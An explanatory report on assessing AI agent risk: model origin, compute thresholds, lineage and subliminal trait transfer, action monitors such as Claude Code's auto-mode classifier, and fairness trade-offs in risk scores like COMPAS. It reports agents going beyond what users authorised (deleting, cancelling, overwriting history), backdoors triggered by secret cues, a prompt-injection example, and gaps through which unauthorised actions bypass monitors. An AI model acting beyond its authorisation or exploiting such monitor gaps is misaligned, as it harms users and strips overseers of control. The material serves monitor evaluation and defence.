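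The risk indicated by a model's origin varies with the kind of harm, so a single rating for each country cannot capture it. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but far more often than American ones. It refused most of the openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. On ability, Chinese origin has lately indicated less danger. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

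All of these results are more consistent with differences in safety training and added safeguards than with country of origin, though nobody has yet varied the training while holding everything else constant. An organisation does not need to know the cause to assess the risk of hijacking, because it can test the model it plans to use.

Origin matters in its own right in two situations. First, if a company sends data to a model that the developer hosts, the developer's government may be able to demand that data. Running a copy of the model on the company's own servers avoids this. Second, a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret cue. Tests that lacked the cue would not reveal the misbehavior, so the buyer would have to rely on its trust in the developer.

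### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is arguably a cause of risk, since more compute generally produces a more able model, and some kinds of harm require ability. Regulators also like it because developers can estimate it before training starts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US export framework from January 2025, which the next administration abandoned, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

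*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would undergo tests and risk assessments, and regulators would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. False negatives are more serious than false positives in such a filter, because the further checks will clear a harmless model above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it does not undergo them.

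A disclosure from December 2026 raises doubts about the compute thresholds now in use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the training that follows a model's first stage. A reply to that post notes that the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

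A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed some of the world's most capable models. The European threshold is a tenth of that and may still cover many of them, but Kaplan adds that many of these models used considerably less than 10²⁶.

Over time, a fixed computing threshold will flag more ordinary models for regulators and miss more of the capable ones. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁶ in three years, and will fall below a 10²⁶ threshold the year after. Developers also keep building larger models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and many of these will be ordinary by then.

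backslashN worries about the consequences for proposed international agreements that would keep AI in check by monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing than inspectors assume, someone could train one on an unmonitored cluster.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Because loss is measured on the model itself, it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and be honest and harmless. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in both ability and conduct.

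### Lineage

Lineage, meaning the earlier models from which a developer made a new one, is the part of a model's origin most likely to be a cause of risk. A developer may train an existing model's weights further, or may use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The new model learns from these outputs as worked examples and picks up skills and habits that are visible in them.

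Distillation may copy abilities unevenly. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32.2% on a test of building software attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The news site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Distillation does not necessarily copy refusals either, and Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection. A buyer should not assume that a distilled model will refuse the same requests as its teacher, even if the two sound alike.

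A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits from it even when the output does not visibly contain them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

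The researchers then repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. They trained a teacher on insecure code, which also made it malicious in conversation, and again had it write numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. The original model gave none, and students of harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

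The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. The reason has to do with how training changes weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. Let *J* describe how much each output shifts when each weight changes, and let *η* be the size of a training step. A student that starts from the same base and takes one step towards imitating the teacher's outputs changes its weights by about *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*. Then

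*s* · *d* = *η*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The product cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the change that produced the teacher, whatever the examples are about. If the student started from a different base model, its weights play different roles and the argument no longer holds.

Here the model's origin is a cause of the risk, because the hidden trait mostly stops spreading when the student model has a different base, even if the training examples stay the same. A record of which model wrote the data and which base the student came from would have revealed the danger, but reading the data would not have. The experiments used simple traits and data from a single teacher model, so they do not show how often this happens in commercial training, where developers mix many sources.

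The most useful parts of the provenance record for a buyer are therefore the base model and the sources of any AI-written training data. If a base model is found to have a harmful trait, the buyer has a reason to retest every model built from it, including those that other companies sell under other names. The developer's word may be the only evidence of lineage, and developers can be wrong or lie. A shared base also doesn't prove that models behave alike, because later training can add or remove traits.

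### Proxies in an action monitor

Action monitors use proxies too, because they infer harm from what a command looks like. A rule that blocks the usual command for deleting a folder will stop an agent from clearing its own temporary files but miss a short program that deletes the customer database another way. The command's wording correlates with harm but doesn't cause it, and the same is true of a developer's location.

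Dziemian and colleagues built their contest around actions that fit the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction in a marketing message tells it to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. Assistants routinely mark emails as read, so the harmful tool call has the same form as the harmless ones. A monitor can tell them apart only if it knows what the user asked for and what the email contained.

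## How does an action monitor decide, and how often is it wrong?

The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode receives what the user asked for, but Anthropic strips out whatever the agent has read, including emails, files and web pages. The monitor would need both to catch a case like the marked email. Anthropic published this design and its error rates in March 2026, and the two are closely connected.

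### From a tool call to a decision

When the agent proposes a tool call, auto mode first checks whether the tool can change anything. Calls that only read files or search code run at once, as do calls that the user has chosen always to allow, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode ignores the broadest of the user's allow rules, such as one allowing any Python script, because they would let the most destructive commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

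Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic did not want routine coding to wait for a classifier, and programmers usually keep a project under version control, which records each change and lets them undo it.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The classifier, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each call first with the block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. One exception covers installing software that the project already lists as required. The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do, which makes it harder to get a deletion through by phrasing it unusually. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents.

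Under the instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission to fix it.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user. OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex works similarly. Of the seven refusals in the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues give, four led the agent to a safer route and three led to a question for the user.

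Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a classifier missed 17% of harmful calls and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried three times would have about a 43% chance of getting through (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier will tend to classify similar calls the same way and the agent can change its approach after reading the reason for a block.

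### What the classifier reads

Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. An agent about to delete a folder might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and a classifier that read the remark might allow the deletion. Anthropic also removes tool results, such as web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions in them that hijack the classifier as well as the agent.

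The classifier still sees the user's messages because it needs them to recognise consent. Anthropic tried a version that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest harmful actions of any version but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic thinks this is because a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to add its own interpretation of events.

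Leaving out the tool results makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found exactly one, or it may have guessed. The classifier can't distinguish these cases because the evidence is in a tool result.

Anthropic accepts this drawback and argues that the classifier rarely needs the results. If a file tells the agent to send secret settings to an outside website, sending them goes against the user's wishes whatever the file contained. This argument works for actions that look suspicious in themselves, but it helps less with the marked email, because the user did ask the assistant to go through the inbox. In such cases, auto mode depends more on a separate probe that scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempted hijack.

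Agents can hand part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript where the user's messages would normally be, so everything the main agent asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over. It checks the subagent's actions again when the work comes back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it, but at that point it only attaches a warning.

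### Fewer false alarms, more missed harms

The classifier decides in up to two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the same model rereads the transcript and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slow stage runs only occasionally.

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

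| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks a call only if both stages object to it. The second stage can therefore only remove blocks, and it removes some correct ones along with the false alarms. Let *m*₁ be the share of harmful actions that the filter misses, and *m*₂ the share of the remaining harmful actions that the second stage clears by mistake:

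share missed overall = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

For the overeager actions, *m*₁ is 6.6% and the two stages together miss 17%, so *m*₂ must be about 11%. On harmless calls, the second stage cancels about 95% of the filter's false alarms, which reduces interruptions from 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls. The second stage also lets through roughly ten more of every 100 overeager actions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the work. A programmer who would otherwise switch off all checks because of the interruptions is much safer with the second stage. A team that gives an agent access to its payment system might prefer the filter alone and accept the interruptions.

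Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

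### How much can 52 cases establish?

A miss rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions means about nine misses. If the 52 were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. An organisation could not tell from this whether auto mode would stop about 91% of overeager actions or only 70%. Anthropic would need about 1,350 cases to narrow the interval to two percentage points either way.

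How much the second stage increases misses is just as uncertain, because the difference between 6.6% and 17% is five or six actions. The second stage can't reduce misses, because it can only remove blocks.

The way the 52 cases were selected is also a weakness, and adding more cases would not fix it. Each came from a session where an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The set leaves out actions that went unnoticed, which are probably also harder for a classifier to recognise. The true miss rate for overeager actions may therefore be above 17%, even among Anthropic's own staff.

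The set of 1,000 data leaks gives a much narrower interval, from about 4% to 7%. But Anthropic generated those leaks for the test, so the interval is only a rough guide to real leaks.

### Anthropic's later tests

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results of the tests behind the decision.

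In one of them, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

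Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that drop could come from fitting the classifier to attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the unseen attacks are better evidence. If the classifier had at first missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the two changes would have lowered that rate to about 7.8%, which suggests that most of the improvement did not come from such fitting. As Anthropic points out, Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

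The company also looked at harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

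The comparison has the advantage of using real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users choose their mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of them with serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 12. If it flags 200 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. The bias could also run the other way, and finding out would require checking unflagged sessions. Anthropic, which sells the product, chose the sessions and ran the grading, and its post does not give the number of sessions in either group.

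Results on hijacking look better still, but they are weaker evidence of the monitor's effect than they seem. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without OpenAI's reviewing agent and 5.83% with it. OpenAI released a new version of the agent soon after the test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster from attacks of this kind, would like to see more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

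### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems, 32 for each of four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent had permission to touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also had a job with almost the same name that the agent had to leave alone.

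An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode carried out the requests in closed-off copies of the systems. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers compared each with the list of permitted items:

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, let through | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
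| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%). The classifier judged 91 of those 142 and missed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of 69 authorised actions (31.9%).

Chance cannot explain the gap from Anthropic's 17%, since even the top of that interval is about 30%. The results differ mainly because the tests used different actions. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, while Anthropic collected actions that had struck someone as wrong. Cancelling a colleague's job looks the same as cancelling one's own unless one knows whose job it is. The agent could find that out by listing the jobs, but the list is a tool result, which the classifier never receives. The test therefore depended heavily on information that Anthropic had chosen to withhold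 from the classifier.

The classifier seems to have relied on the size of an action instead. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suggest that a command with many targets looks suspicious, while a precise command against the wrong target looks routine. They call this explanation tentative because the mix of tasks differed between the groups and the pattern was weaker within single tasks. The classifier also let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions in the branch deletion task, although Anthropic itself gives branch deletion as an example of something auto mode would block.

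Higher stakes made the classifier block more actions but did not make it much better at telling which ones to block. When requests concerned live systems rather than development copies, auto mode blocked 34.8% of authorised actions instead of 9.2%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

The second reason for the gap is that the classifier does not check every action. In many runs, the agent could not find the usual command for a task, so it edited the file where the system kept its list of jobs or stored items. The agent was not trying to evade the classifier, but the file was in the project folder, where auto mode allows such edits without a check.

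This part of the result depends a good deal on how the researchers built their test systems. Most real clusters don't keep their job list in an editable file in the user's project, though some systems do run on configuration files like this. The file-deletion task accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, auto mode would have missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%, still nearly four times Anthropic's figure.

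The researchers also ran the same requests with no permission checks. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without checks and 42 in auto mode. Nearly all the improvement was in tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised restarts of live systems. Each request ran only once in each mode, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

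Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The study covered one agent model and the April 2026 version of auto mode. Anthropic now gives the classifier the state of a repository before commands that could destroy unsaved work. This provides a little of the missing context.

Ji and colleagues do not think their figure contradicts Anthropic's, and they are right, because a miss rate depends on which harmful actions are tested. In August, Anthropic reported another miss rate, 11%, for blatantly dangerous commands planted in a study of human approvers. An organisation whose staff give short, vague instructions on shared systems should expect results closer to those of Ji and colleagues than to any of Anthropic's. It could measure its own miss rate by collecting a few hundred requests from its work, marking which items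 each one permits the agent to act on, and running the agent on a copy of its systems.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents differs from auto mode in what it reads and when it acts. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the March 2026 version, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed an agent's tool use and private reasoning after the session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Anthropic's classifier never sees the agent's private reasoning.

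By October, OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in numbered layers. Layer 0 consists of activation probes. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. The simplest kind takes the list of activations *h* at one point in the text and computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This takes very little computation because the model has already produced *h*. OpenAI's probes can therefore run on every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step, as *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* explains, and pass worrying signals on for closer study.

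Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People respond after these three layers.

This kind of arrangement can miss harmful cases at every layer. If a case reaches a person only when four layers in turn pass it on, and each passes on 95% of the harmful cases it receives, people will see about 81% of them (0.95⁴). Letting later layers also pick up cases that earlier ones did not flag would reduce the loss but take more computation.

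Anthropic acknowledges that reading an agent's reasoning can reveal a bad reason for a harmless-looking step, which a monitor that reads only actions would pass. An agent may also write nothing incriminating and still issue a command that breaks a rule, so a monitor that reads only reasoning would miss it. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. Activation probes might catch some agents whose reasoning and actions both look harmless, if the probe learned the right pattern from its training examples.

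### What a monitor cannot judge

A classifier has no effect on actions that never reach it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions were file edits that skipped the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of them. The same formula as for the two stages applies. If *u* is the share of harmful actions outside the monitor's coverage and *m* is its miss rate on the rest, then

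share missed overall = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

With *u* at 35.9% and *m* at 70.3%, the result is the 81.0% the researchers measured. A vendor that reports only *m* may be reporting the smaller part of the problem. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a 2026 outside test in which coverage was also a main concern. The test found several new weaknesses.

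Gaps in coverage are often deliberate. OpenAI lets Codex act without review inside a sandbox because it assumes nothing there can do much damage, and Anthropic exempts project files from review because it assumes someone can restore them. Both assumptions can be correct at first and wrong a month later, when a colleague moves a live configuration file into the project folder. The classifier's measured error rates would not change when this happens.

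Harm can also build up over many steps. Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to $50 and, through a misunderstanding, issues 400 of them in an afternoon. Each refund is within the rules, but together they cost up to $20,000. Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls in a session, so it could detect the repetition. The pattern would be harder to detect if the refunds were spread over 40 sessions or among several subagents, each with its own transcript. Auto mode's limits of three and 20 wouldn't help, because they count blocked calls and none of these would be blocked. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss without judging anyone's intentions.

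Intent is harder to handle with a cap. The same command to delete a folder may be what the user wanted, a mistake about who owns the folder, or the work of an attacker. More context would often help a monitor tell these cases apart, but each design gives some of it up. Anthropic, for example, withholds tool results from the monitor to keep attackers out.

Sometimes a monitor cannot work out what the user wants because the user has not decided. A user who types "clean up old branches" may not have thought about the copies on the shared server. The transcript and the agent's reasoning and activations then cannot reveal the user's intention, so the system can only ask. Auto mode asks after repeated blocks, and the agent may ask sooner, but a call that the classifier wrongly approves runs without a question. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes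 changes to live systems.

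## Can a risk score be equally accurate for two groups and still burden one more?

A miss rate of 17% or 81% describes a monitor's mistakes over a whole set of actions. An organisation that runs agents from several developers may also want to know whether its monitor treats all the agents alike. It could check whether an alarm is equally likely to be right whichever model set it off, and whether each model's harmless work gets through equally often. Both checks seem reasonable, but a monitor can seldom pass both, and researchers worked out why during an argument over COMPAS.

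### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The news organisation treated any score above 4 out of 10 as a flag, and a new arrest as reoffending, though arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
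|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the tool's false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged as higher risk, and the tool failed to flag white reoffenders much more often than Black ones.

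Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the finding of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying mainly on the last row of the table. A flag was right about equally often for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way whichever group the defendant belonged to.

ProPublica replied to the company that the tool looks different to judges, who are its customers, than to the people it wrongly flags. A judge wants to know how often high scores are right, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway.

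The gap in false positives also appears at a cutoff higher than 4. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated that high. Long criminal records do not fully explain the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) found a considerable gap even among people who faced only minor charges and had similar numbers of earlier offences.

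### One equation behind both sets of figures

Chouldechova's main result is that arithmetic links the two sides' figures. For any group with *H* harmful cases and *N* harmless ones, FPR, FNR and PPV are the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value.

The gate flags all the harmful cases except those it misses:

harmful cases flagged = *H* × (1 − FNR)

PPV is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, so each harmful case flagged comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless ones:

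harmless cases flagged = *H* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by *N* turns the left side into the false positive rate. On the right, *H*/*N* is the same as *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. The result is

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward counts fit, as they must:

| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
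| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

If two groups reoffend at different rates and a risk score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) for both, meaning that the same share of people flagged as high risk go on to reoffend, then the score's false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. This is because PPV and the two error rates together determine the base rate. The equal PPV that Northpointe cited in its defence therefore meant that at least one of the error rates ProPublica complained about had to differ between the groups.

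The Black false positive rate was 1.91 times the white one, and the equation also separates this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the tool's greater success at catching Black reoffenders contributes 1.38. Flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which reduces the ratio by contributing a factor of 0.85. If COMPAS had given both groups the same PPV and miss rate, at their values for all defendants together (61% and 37%), the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

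Equalising the error rates would have made flags less accurate for white defendants than for Black defendants. If both groups had the overall false positive rate of 32% and the overall miss rate of 37%, a flag would have been right for 67% of the Black defendants flagged and 56% of the white defendants flagged. Judges would then have had a reason to take the same flag more seriously when the defendant was Black.

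*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica built the data set behind these figures. The mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. But with the corrected base rate and the same error rates, the equation gives an overall PPV of about 52%, down from 61%. ProPublica's complaint still holds, but COMPAS flags were less reliable than they appeared in either side's figures.

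None of this shows whether the gap was acceptable. Chouldechova also calculated how the gap affects jail time when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. If a flag adds six months in jail, a Black defendant who would not have reoffended serves on average about 1.3 months more than a white one (6 × 0.214).

### Scores instead of flags

Replacing a yes-or-no flag with a finer score does not remove the problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that no scoring method can meet three conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people scored at 0.3 reoffend in both. The other two are that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who reoffend do too.

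The proof is short. In one group, let *x* be the average score of the harmless cases and *y* the average score of the harmful ones. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of harmful cases in it. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or equivalently *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

If harmless people have the same average score in both groups, and harmful people do too, then the same *x* and *y* must satisfy this equation for both base rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, *x* must equal both 1 − *y* and a quarter of 1 − *y*. This is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that every harmful person scores 1, every harmless person scores 0, and the tool makes no mistakes.

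When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then meet all the conditions, although it wouldn't help tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as much as to software, because the proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

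An organisation that cares only about one cutoff can sometimes have both calibrated scores and equal error rates across groups. This is possible because calibrated scores can lack equal PPV, a distinction made in Chouldechova (2017), the longer version of Chouldechova's paper. Suppose half the people in one group are harmful, and a calibrated tool scores 50 of every 100 at 0.8 and the other 50 at 0.2. In another group a fifth are harmful, and the tool scores 32 of every 100 at 0.5 and the rest at about 0.06. With a cutoff of 0.4, both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 20%. But a flag is right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, so anyone who sees only the flag and not the score loses the benefit of calibration. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when such scores exist and report that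 they can remove the error gaps in COMPAS without giving up calibration.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examined how much equality calibration allows when groups are compared by average scores, with no cutoff. In the equation above, *x* determines *y* once the base rate is known, so a designer can equalise the false positives, the false negatives or one weighted sum of the two. Their method makes predictions worse for the group that the tool serves better, by replacing the scores of a random share of that group with the group's average. They proved that no calibrated method can reach the same equality with fewer errors, but they found it hard to accept that chance would decide whose information is used.

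Pleiss and colleagues found it impossible to adjust COMPAS scores so that white defendants who did not reoffend had as high an average score as Black defendants who did not reoffend. Even giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would not have raised their average enough. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the useful remedy was to predict better for Black defendants, by collecting more data or finding more informative features.

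### Two model families

The same arithmetic applies to agents. In an invented example, a company runs two families of models, A and B, for 10,000 sessions each. Harm occurs in 2% of A's sessions and 0.5% of B's. For each family, an action monitor catches 80% of the harmful sessions, and half of its blocks are correct.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 200 | 50 |
| Harmful sessions blocked | 160 | 40 |
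| Harmless sessions | 9,800 | 9,950 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 160 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 0.4% |

With either family, a reviewer who opens an alarm has a 50% chance of finding real harm. But someone doing harmless work with family A is four times as likely to have it blocked as someone using the other family.

This holds even though the monitor judges actions and may not know which model it is watching. If harmless sessions with A contain more borderline actions, such as deleting files that turn out to be the user's own, the monitor will block more of those sessions. If harmless sessions instead look alike in both families, the monitor will wrongly block the same share of each, say 0.4%. About 80% of the alarms for A would then be correct, compared with 50% for B, and a reviewer with limited time would have a reason to open A's alarms first.

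Comparisons between real models can go wrong for this reason. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, about twice as often. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 of each model's flags were false alarms. Then Sol would have 48 flags for real misbehavior and Astra 9, a more than fivefold difference, and most of Astra's flags would be wrong.

The same equation applies to a profile gate, which tends to block many more harmless sessions than a monitor does. Suppose the company replaces the monitor with a ban on family A. The ban stops 200 of the 250 harmful sessions, the same number the monitor stopped across both families, but it blocks 9,800 harmless sessions, compared with the monitor's 200. A ban could still make sense for a permission where a single failure is a disaster, but it would be hard to defend for ordinary office work.

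### Which measure should count?

The ban amounts to giving every session with A a risk score of 2% and every session with B a score of 0.5%, then blocking anything above 1%. Those scores are perfectly calibrated. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) think calibration is desirable but easy to satisfy while discriminating. They use the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood, and ignores income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still turn away people who would have repaid.

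They are even more doubtful about equal error rates. A group's false positive rate depends on everybody in the group, including people far from the cutoff. If one group contains more people of moderately high risk, its false positive rate will be higher even when the tool estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible. Forcing the rates to match then means flagging some low-risk people in one group or clearing some high-risk people in the other, which can hurt members of both.

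Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone. The logic carries over to agents. Let *C* be the cost of blocking a harmless session and *L* the loss from letting a harmful one run. Blocking a session whose risk is *r* saves *rL* on average and costs (1 − *r*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*r* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If a needless block costs $10 and a harmful session costs $190, the cutoff is 5% regardless of the developer. The developer's name may still help to estimate *r*, but so will the user's request and the command itself, and ignoring those would repeat the redlining bank's mistake.

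Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that calibration is the only one of eleven proposed measures that fairness might require. In the paper's example, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The forecaster uses the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No forecaster could predict more accurately, and nothing about the procedure seems unfair to the people in either room.

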